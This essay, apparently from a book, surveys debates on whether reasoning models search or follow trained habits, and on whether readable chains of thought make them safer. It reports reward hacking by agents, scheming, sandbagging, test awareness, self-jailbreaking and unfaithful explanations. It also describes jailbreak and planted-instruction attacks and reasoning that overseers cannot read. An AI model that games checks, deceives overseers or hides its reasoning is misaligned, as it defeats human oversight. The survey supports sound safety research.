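Critics of the 2019 argument, writing mostly in 2022, thought that training would rarely select for search. Hubinger and colleagues had pointed out that a search procedure can be a very compact description of complicated behaviour. Listing every turn through a long maze takes more space than stating a general method for finding routes, so a preference for short programs could favour search even if training used only one maze. The critics replied that short programs can be very slow. One of the shortest ways to sort a list is to shuffle it until it happens to be in order, which for ten different items takes 3.6 million shuffles on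 average. Training a neural network favours the best results from a fixed amount of computation, not the shortest program, and using some of that computation to compare options leaves less for producing better first ideas.

The run-time optimizer in the last row of the allocation model's table supplies 100 bits. To do this by listing candidates and picking the best, it would have to examine 2¹⁰⁰ candidates, about 10³⁰. No computer could do this for each question. A realistic system might compare ten plans, or a million, and most of the 100 bits would then have to come from whatever proposed those plans.

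Defenders of the argument answered that listing candidates is the crudest kind of search. If the system can split the problem into ten parts and settle each with a choice among 1,024 options, it gets the same 100 bits from about 10,000 evaluations. Good search methods also find their own shortcuts. A route finder in a maze can ignore the walls, measure the straight-line distance to the exit and use that to decide which corridor to try first. This works for any two points in the maze. One prominent critic came to accept that a trained system could plausibly work like this, by calling a general search procedure on one subproblem after another. He still expected it to rely mostly on learned, specialized knowledge.

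Readers of Hubinger and colleagues' *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* argued over whether learned rules might be enough. One thought that a large enough set of rules could play chess at any level. The grandmaster-strength network of Ruoss and colleagues has since made that more believable, though it did not match Stockfish. Another reader invented a game that rules could not master. The player starts with a random string of text. Each turn, the player adds an A or a B to the string, and the computer then scrambles it with SHA-256, a standard function whose output looks random. After ten turns, the player wins if the first bit is a 1. No rule of thumb helps, but a player who can run the function and try out sequences of letters will find a winning one after two attempts on average. The first reader agreed and limited his claim to "realistic" tasks, which he admitted he did not know how to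 define.

The arrival of o1 weakened the premise of the efficiency argument. The critics had assumed a fixed amount of computation for each answer, which was correct for a single pass through a network. But training lets reasoning models use more computation wherever it brings in more reward, up to a generous limit, so a method that wastes most of its tokens on dead ends can still win. This does not affect the critics' other point, that proposing good candidates matters more than comparing them. That point leads to the reply that a model's reasoning is itself a learned policy.

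### Demski on o1

Abram Demski, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, argued in November 2024 that o1 had made language models less safe. His first reason was that the more a model's behaviour comes from reinforcement learning, the more exactly developers have to specify what they want. Models like GPT-4 had learned many informal human concepts from text and acted on them sensibly. Asked for a plan to manufacture paperclips, GPT-4 would not suggest using up the solar system. Demski admits he had expected this to be harder to achieve. But he regards the learned concepts as approximations, good enough for ordinary use and liable to fail if a system optimizes hard against them.

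His second reason concerns the chain of thought. If a model writes out its steps only because a user asked, and its answers improve, the improvement probably comes from what the steps mean. Training on correct answers removes that assurance because it reinforces any text that leads to one. Such training may well improve the reasoning, but it may also favour odd phrasings that improve the model's answers for reasons no reader can see, or in the extreme case a private language.

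R1-Zero's mixing of English and Chinese is a mild example of drift from human text, but it is far from a private language. One reader remarked that a model may not drift far if it chooses its next step largely by what it learned from human text. He added that there may be little to drive it further, because the most ambitious goals have the least training data.

The longest exchange under Demski's post was about how often training gives feedback. A reader argued that AI systems would learn to seek power on a large scale only if they had to pursue goals for a year or more without feedback, and that such training is far too expensive to compete. Demski had in mind a less extreme shift, from ordinary chatbot training, which gives feedback on every response, towards chess, which gives a single result per game. He thought o1 had moved in that direction. The reader pointed out that chess programs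 have been superhuman for decades without trying to gain power over anyone. Another commenter noted that a language model, unlike a chess program, has options beyond moves on a board. Feedback in training has since become less frequent, and a single reward may now cover hundreds of commands, though that is still far less than a year of work.

Another reader found it reassuring that a model would earn no reward for proposing to cure cancer by killing everyone. That holds for proposals that a checker can recognize as bad, but the more common problem is a bad method that passes the check. For example, DeepSeek's agents fetched leaked answers, and GPT-5.6 Sol looked up existing fixes, which it did far more often at higher effort. None of this was catastrophic, and it does not show that the models had goals of their own. But it supports Demski's first argument, because with more run-time computation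 GPT-5.6 Sol more often found a way to score well that defeated the purpose of the test.

### Brandes on open-ended reinforcement learning

Nadav Brandes reached a similar conclusion a month later, in *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety* (2024). He considers pure language models relatively safe because they imitate text that people wrote. Imitation puts little pressure on a model to surpass human ability, and next-token prediction gives it no incentive for strategic deception. Reinforcement learning on hard problems changes both, because it rewards solutions even beyond the human level and requires the model to plan.

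He explains planning token by token. In ordinary language modelling, the model learns to predict a first token T₁ and then a second token T₂ given T₁. In reinforcement learning, the reward for the entire sequence T₁, …, Tₙ affects how the model learns to choose T₁. If the first line of a 10,000-token solution sets up a good ending, training makes that first line more likely.

Brandes accepts run-time computation, including chain-of-thought prompting, tool use and even elaborate tree searches, as long as the model inside them has learned mainly by imitation. He also accepts reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards models for responses that people like. One critic asked why, since this method also rewards whole responses. Brandes replied that planning does little to make text likeable but is very useful for solving complex problems. The reply is fair, but it changes his argument.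 The training is then risky because of the kind of task, and scoring whole sequences only allows the model to learn from that task.

The same critic, a machine learning researcher, made the best case for the other side. He imagined a large and a small language model that both have to learn modular arithmetic, such as 6 + 2 mod 5. The large model learns to solve the problems in a single pass from training on answers alone. The small model fails at first, but learns to solve them by writing out its steps when training rewards the full chain for a correct answer. The two then perform equally well. The critic would rather have the small one, because it cannot do the task without its written steps, which people can read and test. He agreed that reinforcement learning makes any given model riskier, but claimed that for any given level of ability, a weaker network that reasons at length is safer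 than a stronger one that doesn't need to.

Brandes rejected the comparison. He argued that developers should first make sure not to exceed a dangerous level of ability, and only then ask which technology reaches the permitted level most safely. He saw it as an advantage that pure language models would remain weaker. He and the critic agreed on much of how reasoning models work, but disagreed about whether anyone could limit ability. The critic thought economic and political incentives would push it up anyway, and companies have kept training more capable reasoning models, as he expected.

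Events have supported Brandes on another point. A reader of *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety* had replied that the usual fears did not fully apply, because developers were using reinforcement learning to get correct answers to questions, not to carry out tasks in the world. Brandes agreed that training on real-world tasks would be far more dangerous, and worried that it would soon be commonplace. It was commonplace by 2026, as DeepSeek's training on software projects shows.

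## The view that reasoning is still a trained policy at work

While a reasoning model works on a problem, its weights stay the same, nothing computes a reward, and nothing requires it to compare options and choose the best. It draws each token from learned probabilities, as earlier chatbots did. If it rechecks a result, that is because training reinforced attempts that included such checks. On this view, reasoning models are still amortized systems, but training has taught them to deliberate instead of answering quickly.

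The visitor with the map might be acting out of habit too. Suppose he has travelled for work for twenty years. He does not know these streets, but he learned in other cities to unfold the map, trace a few routes and rule out the ones through the centre, and he now does this without thinking about how to plan a trip.

*Amortized Reasoning Tree Search* (2026) describes training methods like DeepSeek's as compiling search into intuition, and contrasts them with systems that use a separate scoring network to guide search at run time. If this description is right, the warnings about learned optimizers apply less directly, because a collection of habits need not have a single objective and should work best on problems like those in training.

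Evidence suggests that reinforcement learning changes few of a model's habits. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), Zhang, Lu and colleagues compared a small model before and after such training on 120 AIME problems. Its score rose from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then had the untrained model write the solutions, but used the trained model's choice wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed. This replaced about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Making the untrained model begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, recovered 35% of the gain by itself. Inserting words such as "Wait" by fixed rules did not reproduce the benefit of the later choices, so where the model makes them seems to matter. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports a similar finding.

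Still, 4% of a 6,200-token response is about 250 decisions, and each one affects everything written after it. The borrowed tokens nearly doubled the length of the untrained model's responses. A search program's success might also depend on a few hundred decisions about where to look next. The experiment shows that training changed a small number of choices, but it doesn't show whether those choices together amount to a search.

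### Learning to use a budget of tokens

One formal version of the view comes from meta-reinforcement learning, which trains a system to adapt to new tasks by trial and error. *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Qu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) divides a chain of thought into episodes, stretches of reasoning between words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively". In each episode, the model can use what it found in earlier ones, including its mistakes. It can therefore get better at a problem while its weights stay fixed, provided training has taught it a good procedure for learning from its own attempts.

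Qu and colleagues judge an episode by its progress:

$$r_{\text{prg}}(z_j; c) = J\big(\mu(\cdot \mid z_j, c)\big) - J\big(\mu(\cdot \mid c)\big)$$

Here *c* is the text so far and *z* is the new episode. The policy μ is the model made to stop thinking and give its best answer immediately, and *J* is the probability that this answer is correct. If the model would have been right 30% of the time before an episode and 50% of the time after it, the episode's progress is 0.2. An episode can make progress without containing an answer, for example by ruling out a bad approach.

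A related quantity, cumulative regret, measures how far the whole chain falls short of the best procedure the model could have learned. Suppose that procedure would have success rates of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 after one, two and three episodes, and the model has 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6. The regret is 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.3, or 0.7. Nobody knows the best procedure, so developers cannot minimize regret directly. Qu and colleagues instead add a bonus for progress to the usual reward for a correct answer.

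The researchers first tested whether ordinary training already led a model to make steady progress as it reasoned. They took a 32-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek-R1, cut off its reasoning after different numbers of episodes and made it answer. In chains of 6 to 10 episodes, accuracy rose with each one. In chains of 41 to 45, accuracy stayed flat or fell, and a majority vote over answers from shorter reasoning was more accurate for the same amount of computation. The model could have taken such a vote within its own chain of thought, but it had not learned to. This is what one would expect from a habit that works on familiar problems and stops helping on hard ones. However, the model was trained on R1's written reasoning, not with R1's reinforcement learning, so these results are only indirect evidence about R1.

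The progress bonus helped a little. For one model with 1.5 billion parameters, the average score on five mathematics benchmarks was 54.5% before further training, 55.0% after training on correct answers alone, and 55.9% with the bonus. Replacing the bonus with a length penalty lowered the average to 50.8%.

Setlur and Kumar, two researchers behind the same line of work, say that with short token limits and narrow problem sets, a model can earn more reward by repeating the kinds of solution it already finds most easily. They compare this to finding a good prompt, which fits the effect of "Alright". They expect training to teach a general procedure only if it rewards chains of basic skills, such as proposing a solution, checking it and revising it. This works if the model is better at checking than at solving, because longer chains then end in a correct answer more often. A model that has learned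 to chain skills should also solve harder problems when it can run for longer than it ever did in training.

### Two ways of paying for the same answers

The other formal version is Bayesian. Bayesian reasoning starts with prior probabilities and reweights them by the evidence to get a posterior. In *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, Fan (2026) treats the model before reinforcement learning as the prior and the reward as the evidence. If training maximizes reward minus a penalty for drifting from that reference model, the best possible policy is

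$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(y \mid x)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)}$$

where *x* is the question, *y* a response, *r* its reward and β the strength of the penalty. *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the reference model answers a question correctly 10% of the time, a correct answer earns 1 and an incorrect one 0, and β is 0.25. The formula multiplies the weight of correct answers by e⁴, or about 55, which raises their share to 86%. If the reference model is right only once in a million attempts, the same training raises that to about once in 18,000.

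A program could produce the same distribution without training by drawing many responses from the reference model, scoring them, and picking one at random with probabilities based on the scores. Fan therefore describes run-time search and training as two ways to get the same posterior. He thinks models like R1 combine the two, because they explore at run time and training then builds the results into their weights.

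Optimizing at run time is harder than the formula suggests, because a user's question rarely comes with a way to score the answers. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) uses the model's own probabilities instead. Its algorithm repeatedly picks a random point in the text, has the model rewrite everything after it, and chooses between the old and new versions by a rule that favours more probable text. It aims to raise each response's probability to the fourth power, so that a response twice as likely as another becomes sixteen times as likely. On 500 competition problems, this raised one model's score from 49.6% to 74.8% without further training, while reinforcement learning raised it to 78.5%. The method used almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary use of the model.

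Most of that gain is available with less computation. Favouring likely tokens at each step, with no rewriting, already gave 69.0%. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) reports that the more elaborate method adds to this only if the model already suits the task fairly well. On the harder AIME problems, Zhang and colleagues found no consistent gain from it. Training and run-time computation seem to be interchangeable mainly where the untrained model already assigns high probability to good answers.

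R1-Zero's responses got much longer during training, though they should have got shorter if training did in advance the work that a model would otherwise do at run time. They can get longer because training acts on the whole response *y*, including the chain of thought. It can therefore make a particular way of deliberating more likely, and that may take a lot of computation at run time. Fan limits the equivalence to the objectives and the form of the training updates, and does not claim that real training reaches the ideal policy.

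### Twenty Questions

A study of the game Twenty Questions compares the two forms of payment directly. The player has to identify a hidden target, such as a horse, by asking questions that get the answer yes, no or maybe. Statisticians measure the value of a question by its expected information gain:

$$\mathrm{EIG}(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(\theta \mid y, x) - \log p(\theta)\big]$$

Here θ is the target, *x* is the question and *y* is the answer. With 200 equally likely animals, a question that splits them into two equal groups gives one bit of information, and eight such questions are enough to find the target.

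An existing method, BED-LLM, optimizes this quantity directly. At every turn, it has a language model propose possible targets and questions, estimates each question's information gain, and asks the question with the highest estimate. *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (Kriz, Berthon and colleagues, 2026) moves the calculation into training. Its model, a small version of Google's Gemma 4, writes some reasoning and then a question. In training, the model was rewarded according to the question's expected information gain over a fixed list of 200 animals, with GPT-5 predicting the answers. The trained model does not calculate information gain when it plays.

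A game took 38.9 seconds with the trained model and about 40 minutes with BED-LLM, 61 times as long. The 250 training steps took a little over three hours, about as long as five games of BED-LLM. The trained model also identified more targets in most categories. But BED-LLM relied on the small model's own beliefs about the targets, while the trained model had learned from GPT-5's, so these results don't show that a trained policy is better than calculating at run time.

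Kriz and colleagues also varied whether the model reasoned. Switching on reasoning in the untrained model made it identify fewer targets in all four categories: animals, plants, celebrities and countries. A model trained to ask questions without reasoning improved on animals but did worse than the untrained model on plants. The model trained to reason first did best in all four categories, although it had trained only on animals. Reasoning therefore helped only after training had shaped it, and what the model learned also worked on other kinds of target.

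The model's skill was also limited in the way a habit is. In another run, every animal on the training list was a mammal, so asking whether the target was a mammal earned almost no reward. When Kriz and colleagues then told the model to guess animals of any kind, it did worse than the untrained model on animals that were not mammals. A program that calculated information gain over a list of all animals would have scored the mammal question highly.

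### How deliberation becomes habit

The results of run-time computation often go back into training. Every round of reinforcement learning does this on a small scale, since the model learns from attempts it has just made. Developers can also train a new model on an earlier one's reasoning, as in Gwern's idea of training o1's successor on o1's solutions with the dead ends removed. In the remarks that Willison posted on 16 January 2025, Gwern said the successor gains "a more refined intuition".

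Qu and colleagues used a version of this method. They had models write solutions to 10,000 problems and, after each episode, estimated the chance of success from 20 immediate answers. They kept the reasoning up to the point where that chance was highest, provided it led to a correct answer. They then trained the model on this reasoning and repeated the process.

The effect of shortening a model's reasoning depends on how developers do it. In *Budget Internalization*, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) found that a model trained on artificially truncated reasoning lost much of its ability to benefit from a larger token budget. Training on reasoning that was short to begin with did not have this effect. A model can learn to stop early from the same examples that teach it solutions.

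Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* considers what might happen if developers used far more run-time computation as part of training. One possibility is self-improvement through iterated distillation and amplification, a cycle like the one between search and training in AlphaGo Zero. The rules of Go determined who had won each game, but for most other work the cycle can continue only as long as there is a way to tell better results from worse ones.

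### Whether a habit of searching is still search

The main objection to the trained-policy view is that a learned procedure for searching is still a search procedure. This defeats part of the case for the view. AlphaGo Zero searches during a game even though its weights stay fixed, so fixed weights don't rule out search. Random token sampling doesn't rule it out either, since Karan and Du's program makes random choices while comparing candidates. The lack of a computed reward matters more, because a search has to evaluate its candidates somehow. But a model can do that in writing, by noting that a total can't be right and then abandoning it.

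Some of the remaining disagreement is about words, because people can agree on how the model works and still disagree about what to call it. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) calls run-time computation "un-amortized inference", because the model has to deliberate again for every question. The model does work out each answer separately, but its method for doing so is amortized, because it learned that method in training.

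The dispute is about more than wording when the two descriptions predict different behaviour. A model doing open-ended search should keep trying new approaches while it has tokens left and no good answer, but a model following a trained habit may stop anyway. Zavidnyi and colleagues trained a model with a limit of about 4,000 tokens per attempt. On AIME problems with that limit, it scored 34.8 percentage points higher than before training. With a limit of 64,000, it scored 30.2 points lower than the original model and used only about 5,000 tokens on average. Making it continue, by deleting its answer and adding "Wait" up to four times, did not raise its score. In this model, at least, training had instilled a routine of a certain length.

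The original model improved from 9% at a limit of 8,000 tokens to 79% at 64,000. But 95% of its responses were cut off at the lower limit, so much of the improvement may have come from letting it finish a longer routine. A model would give better evidence of search if it completed its usual reasoning, rejected the result and then made further progress at lengths it never reached in training.

Changing the goal would be another test. If the visitor now wants the most scenic route, he can use the same map and method but compare the routes by a different standard. The taxi driver's habits are of little use to her. A reasoning model that could switch goals as easily, on problems unlike those in its training, would have a general ability to search for whatever it was told to find. If it kept returning to the answers that training had rewarded, even after writing out long reasoning, its deliberation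 would be closer to the taxi driver's habits.

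## The view that written reasoning makes deployed models safer

Whether a reasoning model is searching or following a habit, it does much of its work in text that people can read. Some researchers think this makes it safer than a model that does the same work inside its network. A passenger looking over the visitor's shoulder at the map can see that he is heading for a closed bridge, but she has no such way to inspect a taxi driver's habits. For this reason, Brandes's critic preferred a small model that must write out its arithmetic to a large one that needn't.

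The case also rests on the idea that reasoning helps a model apply its safety rules to new requests. Safety training gives a chatbot examples of requests to refuse, but they can't cover every request, and a chatbot that answers immediately can only judge a new request by its resemblance to those examples. A model with time to think can recall the relevant rule and work out what it implies. In the system card for o1, OpenAI (2024) wrote that reasoning provides "new avenues for improving the safety and robustness" of its models.

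One of these two arguments can fail while the other holds. Thinking may help a model follow rules even if the written reasoning misrepresents how the model reached its answer, but people can oversee a model by reading its reasoning only if the text shows what drives the answer.

### Deliberative alignment

In December 2024, OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* described how the company trained o1 to reason about its safety rules. OpenAI began with a reasoning model trained to be helpful, without any safety data. It put the relevant part of its written safety policy in front of each prompt and had the model respond, which produced chains of thought that cited the policy. It then removed the policy from the prompts, kept the responses that a scoring model rated well, and fine-tuned the model on them, so that the model learned to recall the policy without being shown it. In a final round of reinforcement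 learning, a reward model with access to the policy scored the model's responses. The trained model therefore stores the policy's content in its weights and reasons at run time about how to apply it to each request.

In OpenAI's example, a user asks in a simple letter-substitution cipher how to take payments for a pornographic website without the police tracing him. He tells the model to answer without printing the decoded message. In its chain of thought, o1 decodes the request, identifies the message as an attempt to trick it, finds the rule against helping people break the law, and refuses. On standard tests, o1 resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to make a model break its rules) better than GPT-4o and other leading models. It also refused fewer harmless requests that looked dangerous.

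OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), a study with the evaluation group Apollo Research, describes a harder test. OpenAI taught two models a rule against covert actions, meaning deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to a task. The test used 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments, all unlike the training tasks, and other researchers independently contributed most of its variety. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. In conversations resembling real use, however, deception fell only from 31.4% to 14.2%. The trained models also recognized more often that they were being tested. When the researchers deleted such thoughts from the reasoning, covert actions increased, so the rule may explain only part of the thirtyfold drop.

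OpenAI adds that reading a model's motives from its reasoning works only if training puts no pressure on the chain of thought. Yet deliberative alignment does put pressure on it, because the fine-tuning step teaches the model what its reasoning about safety should look like. A model that cites a rule may therefore be following it or only imitating training examples that cited rules.

Further training can weaken what the model has learned. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming* reports that, in an environment that tests for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), o4-mini sandbagged in none of 600 samples after training against scheming, and in 14 of 600 after more training for capability. The researchers left this analysis out of their final paper because they had not had time to validate it fully. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2026) found that ordinary training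 on mathematics or code can lead models to reason their way around their own safety rules, for instance by assuming that the user has innocent motives.

Models can also keep unsafe behavior after learning to reason about safety. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, trained six small open models on safety reasoning written by stronger ones. The small models learned to reason about safety but still gave unsafe answers, often to prompts that they answered safely on most other attempts. In the models' internal representations, unsafe answers were closer than safe ones to the answers of the model before safety training. Pathmanathan and Huang therefore chose, from eight answers to each prompt, the one that least resembled the earlier model's. This reduced successful attacks by 28% to 35% on three benchmarks but also somewhat reduced general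 ability. Choosing the answer with the highest certainty instead made attacks 46% to 87% more successful.

### More time to think under attack

Developers usually defend models in advance, through adversarial training. It looks for the model *f* that minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{t \in T}\, \mathcal{L}\big(f(t(x)),\, y\big)\Big]$$

where *x* is an input, *y* the right response, and *T* the set of changes that an attacker might make to the input. For each input, training counts the change that does the most damage. But developers have to specify *T* beforehand, and attackers then invent something else.

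Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues tested whether computation during use could help where training falls short in *Trading inference-time compute for adversarial robustness* (January 2025). They attacked OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini while varying how much reasoning effort they requested. The models had not been trained against these attacks and, except in the image tests, had no special instructions for resisting them.

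Many of the tests used arithmetic, where it is clear whether an attack has worked. The prompt told the model to ignore everything between two markers and then solve a problem. The attacker could write anything between the markers, and tried to make the model answer 42, the correct answer plus 1, or seven times the correct answer. In one case the attacker supplied 22 examples of problems answered with 42. The model considered following the pattern, concluded that the examples were in the part it should ignore, and multiplied 66 by 53 to get 3,498.

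| Attack | Task | Attack success as reasoning increases |
|---|---|---|
| Many examples of the wrong behaviour | Arithmetic and competition mathematics | Falls towards zero |
| A program that learns from up to 25 failed attempts | Mathematics and clear-cut rules | Falls |
| Instructions planted in a web page | Answering a factual question | Reaches zero in most settings |
| Numerical vectors optimized against the model, in place of words | Mathematics | Usually falls, but stays high if the attacker can use enough vectors |
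| Harmful requests reworded by a program | Refusing to help | Hardly changes |
| Subtly altered images | Naming what the image shows | Falls slightly, then levels off |

In a few cases, a little more reasoning helped the attacker at first. The attacker wanted the model to find the correct answer and multiply it by seven, which takes some computation, so the model could not do it at the lowest reasoning effort.

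Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview without knowing its effort level. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts to succeed at the lowest of five levels and 22.6 at the highest, but the three levels in between showed no steady improvement. When the testers reused attacks that had worked at one level, the attacks succeeded 36% of the time at the lowest level and 19% at the highest.

Zaremba and colleagues explain the failure on reworded requests by noting that the attacking program removed the obvious bad intent, so answering what remained might not break any rule. They compare the model to a judge. More time helps a judge apply a clear law to an unusual case, but it can't repair a law with loopholes. This explanation is plausible, but it considerably limits the result because real attackers can look for loopholes. The experiments also test only whether a model applies known rules correctly.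 To be safe, a model must also know the rules and tell its instructions apart from the material it is working on.

Attackers can target the reasoning itself. Prompting the models to reason less made attacks more effective, especially on o1-mini. At most effort levels, attacks also succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than in typical ones. The reasoning in those cases may be long because the attack had already confused the model, so the extra reasoning didn't necessarily make the attacks succeed.

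Later work explains some of the exceptions, such as the altered images, on which attackers fooled o1 46% of the time, and still 39% at the highest effort. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) argue in *Get RICH or Die Scaling* that reasoning helps only if training has prepared the model to make sense of the attacked input. They took three image models with different amounts of adversarial training, told each to disregard any text in the picture, and measured how far an attacker remained from making the model write a chosen sentence. In the model with the most adversarial training, the instruction raised this measure from 12.4 to 21.1. It made almost no difference in the model with the second most, and in the model with the least, the attack succeeded despite the instruction.

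*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the text experiments on 12 open models, allowing between 100 and 16,000 tokens of reasoning. With the larger allowance, one model ignored planted instructions about 75% of the time, up from 35%, and protected a secret in its prompt about 80% of the time, up from 60%. As in the earlier study, refusals of harmful requests did not improve.

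Those figures count only final answers. When Wu and colleagues checked the reasoning text instead, more reasoning made the results worse. For planted instructions, one model's score fell from about 90% to below 20%. If every token has at least a chance *p* of containing something an attacker wants, the chance for a text of *L* tokens is at least

$$1 - (1 - p)^{L}$$

For *p* = 1/10,000, this probability is 1% after 100 tokens and 80% after 16,000. The damage depends on the attacker's goal. An attacker who wants a secret only needs to read it in the reasoning, but one who wants the model to send an email needs the model to act. The result still complicates the case for readable reasoning, because text that helps an overseer may also help an attacker. OpenAI reduces this risk by hiding the raw text from users, but that also prevents outsiders from checking it.

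Results for newer models are mixed. *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) put nine reasoning models under repeated pressure to change their answers. Most held up better than ordinary chatbots, but misleading suggestions worked on all of them. In *Climbing the Hill* (2026), an attacking model trained by reinforcement learning succeeded against GPT-5.6 Terra slightly less often at high effort (17.6% of single attempts) than at low effort (19.4%). *Safety Paradox* (2026) reports that extra reasoning protected OpenAI's models against another attack but had inconsistent or harmful effects in several other models. *The One-Pixel of Reasoning* (2026) tests whether a true but misleading statement can change a model's answer. On medical questions, all five reasoning models were easier to mislead than their counterparts of the same size.

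Models also have trouble applying safety rules to conclusions they have to draw themselves. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models harmful requests in short prompts. Every model refused every request when the harmful aim was explicit. When the models had to infer the aim from separate pieces of information, the average refusal rate was between 52% and 60%. More reasoning effort raised that rate, but not to the level for explicit requests.

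An environment can mislead a model without attacking it. *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents in simulated online shops that used sponsored listings, late-appearing fees and similar sales techniques. In a shop with about 70 products per task, GPT-5.6 Sol bought the best product for the user 51.7% of the time at low effort and 90.0% at high effort. In a shop with 2,112 products, at high effort, it bought the best product 90.0% of the time without the sales techniques and never with them. In all 50 failures, it bought something from the first of 88 pages of results. A harness that made the agent settle the user's goal first and check its decision before buying raised the score from zero to 80.0%. The model was able to compare products, but even at high effort it did not look at enough alternatives without the harness.

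### Whether the text is the reasoning

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) calls a chain of thought faithful if it reflects the information that the model relied on to reach its answer. One way to test this is to change a step that ought to matter and see whether the answer changes accordingly. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) used two versions of this test, one that replaced the whole chain with an ellipsis and one that added a mistake implying the opposite answer. On its tasks, models had often settled on an answer before writing out reasons for it.

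In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, on which Albert Einstein almost always appears. They inserted into the model's chain of thought a thought that it should leave him out, and let it continue. Some inserted thoughts gave an extreme reason, hatred of humans, and others a plausible one, such as the use of Einstein's name by pseudoscientific groups. The researchers then asked the model why it had not mentioned him. The study covered 50 such questions, with 100 attempts per model in each condition.

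| Model | Expected item listed: nothing planted | Extreme reason | Plausible reason | Admitted extreme reason | Admitted plausible reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

The text clearly affected the answers. The models' later explanations were much less reliable, and the models often cited respectable reasons, such as a wish to represent different fields. The admission rates may be somewhat too low, because Hao and colleagues appear to have asked even the models that had listed Einstein anyway. The low rates are a reason to read the chain of thought, where the planted reason was plainly visible, instead of asking the model afterwards.

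The experiment can't show that the text includes everything that influenced an answer. A model may follow a written instruction and also respond to influences that it never writes down.

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, changed reasoning that had led to correct answers. They took 600 mathematics problems that nine open models could all solve, and interrupted each chain at one of five points. Some changes were harmless, such as a correct step written by another model. Others added random characters, an unrelated passage from Wikipedia, a false mathematical fact or a wrong step. Each model then continued from the altered text eight times. In most conditions, nearly all problems still had a majority of correct answers.

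The models often corrected the false steps in writing. Expressions of doubt, such as "Wait, no, that's not quite right", normally made up about 15% of sentences and became much more frequent after a disruption. When the model corrected an error this way, the text was useful because it gave the model something to check. On a simple reading of the faithfulness test, a correct answer after a false step is still a bad sign, since false steps ought to produce false answers.

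Another of their experiments suggests that much of the ability to recover comes from the model continuing the text. A model with 1.5 billion parameters recovered on 65.3% of problems when it continued altered reasoning of its own, and on only 67.1% when it continued the reasoning of QwQ-32B, a much stronger model. When QwQ-32B continued the small model's reasoning, it recovered on 97.1%. These switches came about 30% of the way through, so text from later in QwQ-32B's reasoning might have helped the small model more.

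Written reasoning can be useful even when it makes no sense. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) describes models trained on grade-school mathematics problems whose solutions a program could check step by step. A model trained only on valid reasoning still wrote invalid steps for 31.6% of its correct answers to the hardest problems. Models trained on reasoning swapped between unrelated problems never wrote a valid solution, yet they correctly answered 82% of problems of familiar kinds. The researchers caution that useful reasoning may have occurred internally and that they did not measure faithfulness. Still, the result shows that we can't infer from a correct answer that the written steps produced it.

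### When people can no longer read the reasoning

Even faithful text helps an overseer only while its words keep their ordinary meaning, and Demski feared that training would erode that meaning. One proposed safeguard is to have a second model reword the reasoning as it is written, so that hidden patterns in the wording are lost and only the meaning gets through. This works only if the second model varies the text enough to break up those patterns.

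Von Recum and colleagues found that rewording a model's reasoning lowered accuracy more consistently than their other changes did, although they checked that the meaning stayed the same. The rewording removed many expressions of doubt, and the models continued in the same confident style. In seven of the nine models, the reasoning also became shorter, by 22% to 62% on average. These effects offer a more ordinary explanation for the lower accuracy than a hidden code does. Words like "wait", which people can read, seem to affect what a model does next.

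Overseers could no longer read a model's reasoning if it stopped reasoning in words. Instead of choosing a token, a model could feed its internal vector, a long list of numbers, back in as its next input. Researchers call this neuralese. A vector of 5,000 16-bit numbers can hold 80,000 bits, compared with 17 for a token. This could make reasoning more powerful, but it would remove the text that both overseers and deliberative alignment depend on. One researcher who replied to Demski expected models to become more capable and less safe as developers moved from chatbots to readable reasoning, then to drifting language, and finally to vectors.

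In 2026, a writer on AI alignment argued that neuralese, in which a model reasons in internal vectors instead of words, might have a safety advantage. Many things people want from a model, such as a good joke, have no exact test, so training relies on a reward model and risks reward hacking. With neuralese, developers could avoid the reward model by collecting good answers and adjusting the network to make them more likely, working backwards through every step of the reasoning. Ordinary chains of thought don't allow this directly, because there are no small changes between one token and another for the calculation to follow.

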